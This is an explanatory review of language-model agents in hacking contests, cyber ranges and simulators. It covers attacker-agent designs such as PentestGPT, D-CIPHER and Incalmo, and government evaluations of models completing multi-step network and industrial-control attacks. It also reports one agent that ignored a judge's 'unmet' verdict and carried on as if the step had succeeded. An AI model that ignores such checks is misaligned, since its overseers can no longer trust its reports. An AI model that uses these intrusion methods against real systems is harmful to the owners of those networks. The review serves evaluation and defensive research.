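# Strategic reasoning by language-model agents in cybersecurity contests and attack-defence games

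## The contests, the simulated networks and the agents

Strategic reasoning in cybersecurity means choosing the next move in attacking or defending a computer system, with little time, a partial view of the system and possibly an opponent. Security specialists have practised it for decades in hacking contests and on practice networks. Language models now take part in these exercises as attackers, defenders and sometimes both at once. They have already changed who wins the contests. Schneider, Neef and Koch (2026), in *Poster*, look back on twenty years of running a student team in Berlin and write that a team without AI now has very little chance. The exercises make very different demands, so a high score in one is weak evidence of how well a model would do in another.

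### How an agent works

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when engineers run it in a loop in which it reads a description of the situation, calls a tool, receives the tool's output as text, and chooses its next action. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, date this change from 2020 onwards, when tool use and related techniques turned static models into systems that act over many steps.

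Suppose somebody asks an agent which file in a folder contains last year's rainfall figures. The model generates a request to list the folder, and the surrounding software runs the request and adds three file names to the text. One is "weather", so the model opens that file, but it holds only temperatures. Since this result contradicts its first guess, the model opens a file with a less obvious name, finds the rainfall figures and reports the answer. An attacker agent (which tries to break in) or a defender agent (which tries to prevent, detect or undo a break-in) works the same way, with other tools and usually for many more steps.

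The model acts on the computer only through a scaffold, the software that supplies its prompts and tools, stores any memory and may split the work among several models. A test score therefore belongs to a model and a scaffold together. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports results for "GPT-5.5 with Codex", Codex being OpenAI's software for coding agents, and gives every system it compares the same prompts and step limit.

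### Four places to test one

In a capture-the-flag contest, or CTF, the organisers hide a secret string, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable program or system. Recovering the flag proves that a player broke in or solved the puzzle. Most CTFs today are jeopardy-style, which means that teams solve separate, fixed puzzles in categories such as web security, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Schneider and colleagues describe contests that run for 24 to 48 hours, with at least five puzzles of rising difficulty in each category. Every team gets the same puzzles, each with a description, some files and perhaps a remote server to probe. Nobody interferes with a team's work, and teams compete only through a scoreboard that ranks them by how many puzzles they solve and how fast.

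This format suits agents well because the whole task fits into a prompt and a flag is either right or wrong. Schneider and colleagues expect such contests to become a competition over who can spend the most on AI subscriptions or hardware.

Attack-defence contests were the dominant kind twenty years ago and are harder to host. Each team receives an identical virtual machine running about eight vulnerable services. It must fix the flaws in its own copy without breaking the services, while exploiting the same flaws in other teams' copies. The organisers plant new flags every round, so a team has to automate any attack that works. The opponents are live and can fix a flaw partway through the match. Scoring rewards captured flags and availability, the share of checks in which a service still works for its legitimate users. At DEF CON, the best-known hacking conference, the score was flags won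 minus flags lost, multiplied by availability, according to *Argumentation Models for Cyber Attribution* (2016). Multiplying by availability deters teams from defending themselves by switching the machine off.

What each side can see is lopsided. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, set language-model agents against each other in 15-minute matches on Hack The Box, a commercial training platform. Each team's defender agent held the administrator's password to its own machine, while its attacker agent had nothing but the network address of the opponent's. (The first two authors work at Alias Robotics, which sells the agents under test.)

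A cyber range is a practice network. NIST's *Cyber Ranges*, a one-page definition from the US standards institute, describes an interactive simulation of an organisation's network, systems, tools and applications, which may mix real hardware with virtual machines. The simulated company may be fictitious, but it runs real software. Liu and colleagues, at Fudan University, built eight such networks containing 156 internal machines. At the hardest setting, the agent receives only the address of an entry point. Easier settings add a map of the network, and then a list of known flaws with hints. Success is measured by how far into the network the agent gets, and a separate program checks each claimed success against evidence from the running machines.

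Many ranges have no opponent. Some of the Fudan networks contain antivirus software or decoys (fake machines or services that expose anyone who touches them), and the design also allows for a monitoring operator that reacts to suspicious behaviour. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) adds a language-model defender agent to the network, which brings the range close to an attack-defence match, except that one side only attacks and the other only defends.

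The last setting, the simulator, gives up real software altogether. Players pick from a short list of abstract actions, and a program works out what happens. A much-used example is CAGE Challenge 2, which Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, describe from inside the Australian defence research group that ran it, on its own CybORG software. The attacker starts in control of one office machine and tries to reach a server on which a factory depends. The defender has 145 actions, most of them a verb plus a target: examine this machine, place a decoy there, wipe that one and restore it. It sees only part of the network's true state. At every step it receives a score, and the best possible score is zero:

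score = −0.1 × (user machines lost − 1) − (servers lost) − (1 if it restores a machine) − 10 × (1 if the attacker disrupts the factory server)

"Lost" means that the attacker has full control. The "− 1" excludes the machine on which the attacker begins, because the defender cannot clear it. Under this formula, the defender has to judge when restoring a machine is worthwhile. Restoring a captured server subtracts one point but saves one point in each later step, so the defender recovers the loss almost at once. Restoring an office machine also subtracts one point but saves only a tenth of a point per step, so recovering the loss takes ten steps, unless the attacker was about to use that machine to get further into the network.

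The three attackers in CAGE Challenge 2 follow fixed rules. One starts with information about the network and goes straight to the factory server, another explores every machine it can find before moving on, and the third does nothing, to test for false alarms. Most entrants were programs trained by trial and error, but a language model can play the same game once somebody describes the situation in text.

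Simulators let researchers run many games. Kiely and colleagues ran each pairing of defender and attacker 1,000 times at each of three game lengths, whereas Balassone and colleagues had 23 matches in all. However, an agent that plays well in a simulator may be unable to operate a real machine.

### Three abilities under one name

"Strategic reasoning" covers at least three abilities in this literature, and an agent can have one without the others.

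One part of strategic reasoning is planning a long sequence of steps, in which early steps matter only because they make later ones possible. Cyber ranges test this best. In the networks that Liu and colleagues built, most machines are unreachable from outside, so the agent has to break into one machine and use it to reach the next, a technique called lateral movement. The agent may have to find a hidden web page, use it to gain a foothold on a machine, and obtain administrator's rights there before it can reach the databases behind it. A hard jeopardy puzzle can require the same kind of planning on a smaller scale. CAGE Challenge 2 requires less of it, because the attacker's route always consists of the same five kinds of step.

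Strategic reasoning also includes dividing limited effort, which means deciding which target to try, how long to persist and when to give up. A full jeopardy contest tests this by setting dozens of puzzles under a single time limit, but a benchmark that gives the agent one puzzle at a time does not. *CTFExplorer* (2026) tests it by giving the agent several web targets at once, and the Fudan ranges do something similar by including services that have no flaw to find. Attack-defence contests add a choice between attacking and defending, at least for human teams. Balassone and colleagues fixed that division before the match by running a separate agent for each job in parallel.

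The third ability is anticipating an opponent who adapts. Among these settings, only attack-defence contests, ranges with a live defender, and simulators in which both sides can change their play can test it. Jeopardy puzzles do not adapt, and decoys can fool an agent but stay where their owner put them. The attackers in CAGE Challenge 2 are scripted, and the most successful approach in Kiely and colleagues' comparison was to recognise which script was running and hand over to a defender trained against it. This is a useful skill, but it does not require thinking about what the attacker expects.

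Even in an attack-defence game, a good result alone doesn't show that an agent reasons about its opponent. The agent can win by repairing its own machine and attacking the other one without considering what the opponent might do. To test for that reasoning, an experimenter needs to either read the agent's logs closely or use a game in which the right move depends on what the other side is likely to do.

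### Games with a known answer

Game theory provides such games. A game is zero-sum when one side's gain equals the other's loss. For example, a defender has two servers but can watch only one. The first holds payroll records worth 3 to an attacker, and the second hosts a public website worth 1. An attack succeeds only on the unwatched server. The table shows the attacker's gain, which is also the defender's loss.

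| | Defender watches payroll | Defender watches website |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker tries payroll** | 0 | 3 |
| **Attacker tries website** | 1 | 0 |

A predictable plan loses in this game because the opponent can exploit it. If the defender always watches payroll, the attacker takes the website every time, and the defender only has to watch payroll if the attacker always tries it. Each side does better with a mixed strategy, which chooses among moves at random with fixed probabilities.

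If the defender watches payroll with probability p, an attack on payroll gains 3 × (1 − p) on average and an attack on the website gains p. The defender wants neither target to be the better choice for the attacker, so it sets the two gains equal. This gives p = 3/4 and an average loss of 3/4 whatever the attacker does. By the same reasoning, the attacker should try payroll only a quarter of the time. When both play this way, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing only its own plan.

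In the solution, the attacker makes three quarters of its attempts on the server worth a third as much as the payroll server, because the defender is usually guarding payroll. An agent that argues "payroll is worth more, so attack payroll" has ranked the targets correctly but has not considered the defender.

Equilibrium play is a safe standard, but it isn't always the best play. Against a careless defender who watches each server half the time, the attacker gains 1.5 on average from trying payroll and 0.5 from trying the website, so the attacker should try payroll every time. Noticing and exploiting such carelessness is a further skill. In *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI*, Zhu (2025) cautions more generally that play may never settle into an equilibrium, because real intrusions are often short, and the players learn and the systems change along the way.

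So far both sides have moved without seeing each other's choice. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits first and the other responds. This often fits computer defence better, since a defender configures the network before the attacker arrives. The attacker's gain then depends on what it can observe. If it learns the defender's probabilities but not today's choice, it still gains only 3/4 on average, but if it learns today's choice, the defender's best option is to watch payroll and lose 1 every time.

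Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, recall that the Stackelberg and Nash solutions coincide in finite two-player zero-sum games. They can differ in other games. In one small example that is not zero-sum, the leader gets 1 at the only Nash equilibrium but 2.5 by publicly committing to choose between two actions by a fair coin toss. This commitment leaves the follower indifferent between its options, and the theory assumes that the follower then picks the one that is better for the leader. Their security examples come from police checkpoints at Los Angeles airport and air marshals on flights, where the two sides' interests are not exact opposites.

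Hacking contests are only partly zero-sum. In a match between two teams, one side's win is the other's defeat, but the points need not balance, because a team that breaks its own service loses availability points that nobody else gains.

### Two contests for machines

Automated systems competed in attack-defence contests before language models could. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC) in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Seven systems remained from a field of more than 100 teams. They received programs that nobody had analysed before. According to DARPA's *CGC* summary, they had to find the flaws unaided, protect their own machines, search a closed network for weaknesses in their opponents' machines, and keep the software working. DARPA's accounts of the final's length range from just over eight hours to nearly twelve.

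DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) reports that Mayhem, by the Pittsburgh team ForAllSecure, came first, ahead of Xandra and Mechanical Phish. Mike Walker, who ran the programme, called the result a proof of principle for defence at machine speed. The organisers of DEF CON's own contest invited Mayhem to play against people, making it the first machine to do so, and Walker said that any finish except last would be shocking.

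None of the 2016 systems used a language model. Their techniques included fuzzing and symbolic execution, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), a report by the winners of DARPA's later contest. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Symbolic execution treats inputs as unknowns and works out which values would make the program reach a given point in its code.

The successor, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025 and centred on language models. It had no attacking side. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source software, and the systems had to find and repair them and judge whether reported bugs were genuine. DARPA's scoring guide (2025) gave repairing a flaw three times the weight of finding one. Seven finalists worked without human help for about 143 hours. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) put each team's budget at $85,000 for cloud computing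 and $50,000 for language-model use in *SoK*, an analysis by organisers and finalists.

Team Atlanta won the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, 37% of planted flaws were found and 25% were repaired. The seven systems also found 18 real flaws in addition to the planted ones.

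Of the three abilities, the final mostly tested the division of effort. Zhang and colleagues explain that a submission lost up to half its value as time ran down, while the penalty for inaccuracy was mild, with a system that was right only half the time on a project losing about 6% of its points there. A team could therefore guess early without losing many points.

Not all of the entries were agents in the sense of a model that runs its own loop. Every finalist ran fuzzers, and two relied on fuzzing alone to produce working proofs of a flaw. Trail of Bits, in second place, used language models only where older tools fell short, and avoided the most expensive reasoning models. Theori, in third, built its whole system around agents and gave them as much autonomy as it could.

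## How an attacking agent makes and revises a plan

An attacker agent seldom knows enough at the start to make a plan that won't need revising. It guesses how a network is connected, tries something, and then finds, for example, that a password has expired or that it can't reach a target machine. Designs for these agents differ mainly in where they store the plan between steps, who may change it, and how much information they keep from a failed attempt. Many of these designs come from research on penetration testing, in which an organisation has specialists break into its own systems to find weaknesses.

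### The plan as part of the conversation

The simplest design is a single loop with no separate plan. The model's planned steps appear in the same running text as the results of its commands, and the model revises those steps by adding to the text.

*PentestGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) recorded how planning went wrong with the models of the time. (One author works at Alias Robotics.) The study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard on 13 practice machines, divided into 182 subtasks. Certified penetration testers typed in the commands the models proposed, even when the testers could see a mistake. GPT-4 did best, completing 95 subtasks and five whole machines, none of them hard.

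The models failed most often because they lost context. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the output of one scanning tool could push earlier discoveries out of it. The models also fixated on whatever they had tried last and worked on one service to exhaustion before looking at another, whereas human testers survey the whole target first. They were especially prone to password guessing, which they proposed 235 times where the known solution did not call for it. Deng and colleagues suspect the models learned this from reports of real break-ins.

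### A tree of tasks

PentestGPT, the tool that came out of this study, keeps the plan in a separate written tree. The trunk is the whole job, the branches are its parts, and the leaves are single tasks, each with a status such as "to do" or "failed". One model session maintains the tree and chooses the next task. A second session, started new for each task, turns the task into commands. A third summarizes the output so that the first can update the tree.

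A model can introduce errors when it copies out a tree, so Deng and colleagues describe a check for PentestGPT that rejects any update that changes more than the leaves. However, *Guided Reasoning in LLM-Driven Penetration Testing Using Structured Attack Trees* (Nakano, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2025), which used PentestGPT as its baseline, states that PentestGPT has no working function for this check.

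Suppose a small firm has five machines. Anyone can reach its website and its mail server from outside. Behind them are a reception PC, an accounts PC and a records server, and the agent has to read a file on the records server. It has entered the website and found a staff password there. It then tries to use the password to move to the accounts PC, and fails. The tree now looks like this:

| Task | Status |
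|---|---|
| Find machines reachable from outside | Completed: website, mail server |
| Enter the website | Completed: found a staff password |
| Move from the website to the accounts PC | Failed |
| Move from the website to the reception PC | To do |
| Enter the mail server | To do |

The model picks one of the two remaining tasks. The mail server stays on the list however many pages of output have gone by, which the single loop could not guarantee. But marking a task "failed" doesn't explain why it failed. The password may be wrong, or the accounts PC may accept connections only from the reception PC. Unless the model writes down why beside the task, it has no reason to try again once it has reached the reception PC.

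PentestGPT, running on GPT-4, solved six of seven easy machines and two of four medium ones, compared with four easy and one medium for GPT-4 on its own. Getting into one machine required using two services together. GPT-4 on its own found the weakness in the first service but never connected it to the second, whereas PentestGPT went back and forth between them and got in. The tree was only partly responsible for the improvement. When Deng and colleagues kept the tree but removed the separate session that writes commands, the system did only slightly better than plain GPT-4. When they removed the tree and kept the rest, it did worse than plain GPT-4, because the extra text from the other modules took up too much of the conversation.

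Agents still could not break into hard machines, since a better-organized plan does not add the knowledge needed to do so. Weaker models also failed to keep the tree in order. Nakano and colleagues saw Gemini 1.5 receive a valid scan of a machine, then create a new tree from scratch and request the same scan again.

### A fixed menu of moves

Nakano and colleagues responded by giving the model a predefined tree instead of letting it design one. The tree contains 30 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Ordinary code stores each technique's description, its status, any findings, and the techniques that may follow it. The model summarises each result, recommends a status and chooses the next technique from the permitted list. If a task fails, the code returns the model to its previous choice and removes the failed option. Five invalid commands count as a failure.

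They compared this design with PentestGPT on ten Hack The Box machines containing 103 subtasks, again with a person running the commands.

| Model | Subtasks completed with PentestGPT | Subtasks completed with the fixed tree |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 13.5% | 71.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 16.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4 | 75.7% | 78.6% |

The two weaker models went from finishing no machines to finishing four each. GPT-4 finished five with either design, though it often needed far fewer queries with the fixed tree. The paper's totals do not quite match its machine-by-machine counts, but both show the same pattern.

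An agent limited to a fixed tree of techniques cannot use any technique outside it. Nakano and colleagues expect less restricted agents to do better in the long run, as models improve at planning. They expect the fixed tree to remain useful for small models and for tests that limit what the attacker may do.

### A planner and its executors

*D-CIPHER* (Udeshi, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for jeopardy-style puzzles that divides the work between agents. A planner keeps the full history of its plans, the tasks it has handed out and the reports it has received. For each task, the scaffold starts a new executor with an empty history. The executor sees its instructions, its own reasoning and its last five actions with their results. When it finishes, it returns a summary, and the scaffold discards the rest of its work.

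On the five-machine network, the planner would give the executor the task "move from the website to the accounts PC". The executor tries several approaches and finds that the accounts PC accepts connections only from the reception PC. If the summary includes this, the planner's obvious next task is to move to the reception PC and try the password again from there. The planner will probably give up on the password and turn to the mail server if the summary records only that the password did not work. It has no list of open tasks, so it must also recall the mail server from its own earlier messages.

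Udeshi and colleagues saw this on a cryptography puzzle. Each new executor had to examine files that the previous one had already examined, and the executors made mistakes. EnIGMA, an earlier system with a single main agent, solved the same puzzle by repeatedly refining one program.

Overall, the planner helped. On a benchmark of 200 puzzles from past contests, D-CIPHER with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 19%, compared with 14% when one executor worked without a planner. With GPT-4o, the scores were closer, at 10.5% and 9%. A strong planner did not make up for a weaker executor. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet planned for the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, they solved 13%, slightly less than Sonnet working without a planner. A third agent, which explores each puzzle and writes the planner's opening instructions, sometimes did harm. In one case it followed a misleading piece of encoded text, and its instructions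 set the whole team to work on the wrong problem. Without this agent, Sonnet's score rose to 22%, although GPT-4o's fell by one percentage point.

The behaviour of such a system also depends on the model's numerical settings. In *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, Shao, Rani and colleagues (2025) varied three settings in D-CIPHER on 50 puzzles: temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word; top-p, which cuts off the least likely words; and the maximum length of each reply. Claude Sonnet 4 solved the most puzzles, 38, with temperature and top-p both at their maximum of 1 and a limit of 4,096 tokens (word fragments). Shao and colleagues conclude that randomness helps a strong model explore.

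That conclusion is uncertain. All three comparisons peak at the same default configuration with the same score, so the peak is probably one run counted three times. Sonnet solved 38 of 50 puzzles in that configuration and 32 to 34 at most other top-p values, a difference that a lucky run could explain. GPT-4.1's score barely changed with temperature, but it fell from 20 to 10 when the reply limit doubled to 8,192 tokens, which is harder to attribute to luck. Changing the model mattered far more than changing temperature or top-p. With the default settings, scores ranged from 4 for Llama 4 Maverick to 38 for Sonnet. The most common reason for failure was missing knowledge, while badly delegated tasks were among the rarest.

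### Planning in larger moves

D-CIPHER's executors still have to get every command right. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incalmo* that the model should not write low-level commands at all. (Lucas works at Anthropic, whose models they used.) In their system, the planner specifies a task, such as finding the machines on part of a network or entering one of them, and a specialised agent carries it out with established methods. Separate services store what the system has learned about the network, maintain an attack graph (a diagram of the possible states of the intrusion and the steps between them) and track captured machines. The planner can look up this information when it needs it, instead of keeping it all in its context window.

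Singer and colleagues built 40 networks of 22 to 50 machines and counted an attack as successful if it captured at least one key machine or set of data. With Claude Sonnet 4, Incalmo succeeded on 37 networks. The best alternative, the same model with an expert's instructions and an ordinary command line, succeeded on 3. In ten networks the researchers studied closely, such command-line agents completed 1% to 30% of the necessary tasks. They pursued irrelevant goals, got commands wrong, lost access to captured machines and filled their context windows with old output.

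Good tools without a model were not enough either. Caldera, an established attack program with more than 1,000 ready-made actions but no language model, made little progress on the same ten networks. With Incalmo's layer, even Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, succeeded on most of the 40 networks.

Incalmo's planner can choose only actions that somebody has built an agent to carry out, and Singer and colleagues tested only publicly known flaws. Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) add in *Autonomous Adversary* that a layer of such agents hides the difficulties that most often stop a real attack, such as recovering from a malformed command. That objection is fair if the aim is to measure the model, but Incalmo's result is more relevant if the aim is to learn what an attacker could do with a model and good software.

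A simpler layer only checks what the model proposes. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes STRIATUM-CTF, which blocks any action the system cannot run. STRIATUM-CTF came first among 22 teams at a university contest, ten points ahead of the best human team. It is unclear from this result how much the checking contributed.

### Teams with a shared record

In D-CIPHER, one executor learns what another has found only if the planner passes it on. Other designs give all the agents a shared record. A shared record suits jobs such as a multi-stage penetration test, in which, according to *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), no single agent is responsible for the whole task.

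The system in *When LLMs Team Up* (2026) has a strategist, a validator and a separate executor for each category of puzzle. The scaffold saves every command, its output and any resulting files in a workspace for that round, where the validator can inspect them. *CTFExplorer* handles failure more explicitly. It sends a series of short-lived agents with small budgets at each web service, and each agent records its findings and failed attempts in a shared state for the next. An agent may extend its budget up to four times if it makes a good case for continuing. After three agents have failed, a critic suggests a change of direction. On the five-machine network, such a system would keep a record of both the failed move to the accounts PC and the observation that explained it, if the agent reported both.

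Adding agents does not reliably improve results. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) compared many frameworks and found that some teams of agents performed poorly, and that collaboration can add overhead and even conflict. In the highest-scoring framework, one agent explored the site and drew up suggestions, then several identical agents followed different suggestions in parallel, almost independently. When agents do need to cooperate, the paper favours a shared memory that stores facts and relationships as a graph, because less information is lost than when agents send each other messages.

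### Who should write the plan

Mamun and colleagues at the National Research Council of Canada and the University of Windsor tested how much an agent gains from a plan written by a human expert. They did the study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Their test network was an isolated copy of a typical company's Windows system, with several machines and a separate server area.

The agent begins on a machine it already controls, and its goal is to read a protected file elsewhere. The first scenario has nine steps, including cleaning up afterwards, and requires the agent to take on an administrator's identity and make a single move to the target. In the second, which has ten steps, the agent has to pass through an intermediate workstation and change identity twice.

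The agent's plan came from one of three setups. In the first, an expert wrote the list of steps and a test for whether each one had worked. In the second, the agent received background facts about the network and wrote its own steps and tests. In the third, full autonomy, the agent received only the goal and whatever it could observe from its starting point. It explored in several rounds and drew a map of the network each time. Ordinary code then merged the maps, giving the agent's observations priority over its inferences.

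In all three, one session of the model planned and issued commands, separate software ran them on the test network, and a second session judged from the output whether each step had succeeded. Based on that judgement, the planner moved on, tried another method or stopped. The table shows steps completed out of steps planned, for the best of several runs.

| Model | Scenario 1: expert's plan | Scenario 1: own plan | Scenario 1: full autonomy | Scenario 2: expert's plan | Scenario 2: own plan | Scenario 2: full autonomy |
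|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9/9 | 10/20 | 16/20 | 6/10 | 4/20 | 10/20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9/9 | 19/20 | 5/20 | 6/10 | 8/20 | 7/20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9/9 | 6/13 | 2/10 | 5/10 | 2/15 | 3/16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3/9 | 5/9 | 4/11 | 4/10 | 2/11 | 3/11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1/9 | 2/10 | none | not reported | not reported | not reported |

The fractions of steps completed are not comparable across arrangements, because an agent that writes its own plan also decides how many steps the plan has and what counts as completing them. Under full autonomy, Sonnet completed 16 of 20 steps, but reaching the target was among the four it missed. Opus, following its own plan, missed only one step, obtaining the administrator's credentials, and found another way to read the protected file.

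Even so, the expert's plan clearly helped the stronger models in the first scenario. Three of them completed the whole chain, and Sonnet needed 17 minutes and 129,000 tokens, compared with more than three hours and 1.25 million tokens without the plan. Part of this advantage comes from knowing that this particular route exists. The plan also puts the steps in a sensible order, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

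In the second scenario, no model got past six of the ten steps even with the same information. Mamun and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is often carrying out and verifying steps that depend on each other, more than thinking of them. Their logs support this, showing that agents kept repeating an action with superficial changes. Under full autonomy, for example, Sonnet tried 15 times to obtain one set of credentials, used about 260,000 tokens and never produced evidence of success.

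A worse habit was to continue as if a failed step had succeeded. In another run, Sonnet failed to find new credentials, and the judge correctly marked the step as unmet. The agent went ahead anyway and reused an old password on a machine where it was invalid, which ended the attack.

### Hand-built designs against a general-purpose agent

If execution is the bottleneck, elaborate planning designs may add little. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 30 web puzzles covering 14 kinds of flaw. The puzzles come from a public collection by XBOW, a company that makes an automated attack system. XBOW has not published its solutions, so the models are less likely to have seen them in training. The researchers solved all 30 puzzles by hand so they could see where each agent went wrong.

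The researchers built three designs. The simplest is a lone executor. The second adds an evaluator, which reads the executor's reason for each action and can make it reconsider up to three times. The third adds a planner, which explores the site first and gives the other two a plan to follow. Each design had at most 50 steps and three attempts per puzzle. For comparison, they also ran claude-code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, once per puzzle with no security-specific design.

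| System | Solved at least once | Solved in all three runs | Successful runs | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor, GPT-4.1 | 9/30 | not reported | not reported | $1.43 | 162 s |
| Executor, GPT-5 | 19/30 | 12/30 | 45/90 | $0.90 | 337 s |
| Executor and evaluator, GPT-5 | 19/30 | 14/30 | 50/90 | $0.64 | 799 s |
| Planner, executor and evaluator, GPT-5 | 19/30 | 16/30 | 53/90 | $0.59 | 926 s |
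| claude-code, Claude Opus 4.5 | 19/30 | one run only | 19/30 | $1.26 | 285 s |

None of the extra parts raised the maximum above 19. They made success more consistent and cut the cost by about a third, but nearly tripled the time. Without a plan, the executor working alone tended to get sidetracked. On one puzzle it found a way past the site's filter, failed to use it, and spent much of its remaining budget searching the site's images for the flag.

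The comparison favours the hand-built designs, because they had three chances at each puzzle and claude-code had one. In an average single run, the best of them solved between 17 and 18 puzzles, slightly fewer than claude-code's 19. The models also differed, so the gap may have nothing to do with the scaffold. The off-the-shelf agent, claude-code, cost about twice as much and took a third of the time. It rarely started helper agents, so it worked mostly as a single loop.

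The planner identified the right kind of flaw on 23 puzzles, and the team failed on only four of those. Bouchari and colleagues therefore consider recognising the flaw the main bottleneck. Mamun and colleagues found that the trouble was in execution, probably because their tasks were different. A web puzzle has one flaw on one site, so most of the work is spotting it, while an attack across several machines requires many steps to work in order.

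Bouchari and colleagues also suggest that the shared ceiling reflects fundamental limits in how language models reason about security, but their failure analysis only partly supports this. The agents missed flaws in a site's business logic because they searched for familiar technical errors and did not consider how the site should behave. But the planned design failed three puzzles because the attack required a web browser, which no agent had. With a browser, the ceiling might have been 22.

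### Do scaffolds still matter?

The argument against planning scaffolds is that better models gain less from them. The simplest design by Bouchari and colleagues solved 9 puzzles with GPT-4.1 and 19 with GPT-5, and no later addition to the scaffold raised that total. The fixed attack tree more than quadrupled the scores of weak models but raised GPT-4's score by only three percentage points. Much of PentestGPT's benefit to 2023 models came from keeping track of information they lost and widening their focus, and stronger models need less of that help.

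Incalmo is the best evidence on the other side. With the same model, Singer and colleagues' scaffold raised the number of networks attacked successfully from 3 to 37, a far larger effect than any planning design has shown on single puzzles. But the scaffold did much more than organise the plan. It also handled detailed execution and record-keeping, the tasks on which agents a model generation later failed in the study by Mamun and colleagues. Consistency also matters, because an attacker who gets one attempt before the defender notices cares more about the 16 puzzles solved every time than about the 19 solved at least once.

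Scaffolds that tell a strong model what to try next are probably losing their value, while those that carry out steps reliably and check whether they worked are probably still very useful. The second kind may lose value too. The models in both 2026 tests date from 2025, and a newer model that makes fewer mistakes at the command line would need less of Incalmo's help. Running a current general-purpose agent on Incalmo's 40 networks, with and without the extra layer, would test this directly.

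## How far attack plans carry when nobody defends

For years, evaluators compared attacker agents by how many puzzles they solved, but this stopped separating the best models once they could solve nearly all of them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models, keeps a private set of puzzles at four levels of difficulty, the highest aimed at specialists with at least ten years' experience. No model solved a puzzle at that level before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It scored about 93% one level down, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

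AISI also converts puzzle results into a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, but its puzzles were soon too short to measure the horizons of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The six longest puzzles take experts between 8 and 12 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and it also solved the sixth every time once AISI lifted its limit on tokens.

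Models have reached top scores on newer benchmarks just as quickly. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether models can write working attacks on 41 flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. In results published in July by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), the most capable models ran code of their own choosing on the target in an average of 20 of the 41 cases. Later that year, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score, according to SecurityWeek.

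Puzzles also miss a common failure. *CyScenarioBench*, from Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, describes models that do well on single tasks but fail when they have to sequence them or fix their own errors. Evaluators therefore began testing models on long attacks in which each step depends on earlier ones.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI built two cyber ranges for this purpose. "The Last Ones" simulates a company with about 20 machines on four subnets. The agent starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. The intended route has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. The agent has to survey the network, steal credentials, move between machines and work out what unfamiliar programs do. Its score is the number of steps it completes. "Cooling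 Tower" has seven steps and simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which runs machinery in places such as factories and power plants.

Folkerts and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, estimated that The Last Ones would take a human expert 14 hours. AISI gave a figure of about 20 hours in later posts. The best attempt in the study completed 22 of the 32 steps, but those 22 accounted for only about 6 of the 14 hours. The remaining ten would take an expert an average of about 48 minutes each, compared with 16 minutes for the completed steps, so counting steps makes an unfinished attack look closer to completion than it is.

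The scaffold is very simple. It runs one model in a loop, with standard security tools and a budget of up to 100 million tokens per attempt. That is far more text than fits in a context window, so the software condenses older parts of the history as the attempt goes on.

### From two steps to complete attacks

Folkerts and colleagues compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The table adds AISI's later results on The Last Ones.

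| Model | Token budget | Average steps, of 32 | Complete attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | none |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 100 million | not reported | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | not reported | 3 of 10 |

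With only ten attempts each, the difference between 3 and 6 complete attacks could easily be luck, but luck could not explain the rise from under 2 steps to complete attacks.

Cooling Tower went unsolved for longer. The newest models that Folkerts and colleagues tested completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of its seven steps. The first version of Mythos Preview also failed to complete it, though AISI notes that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so the result is weak evidence of its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so.

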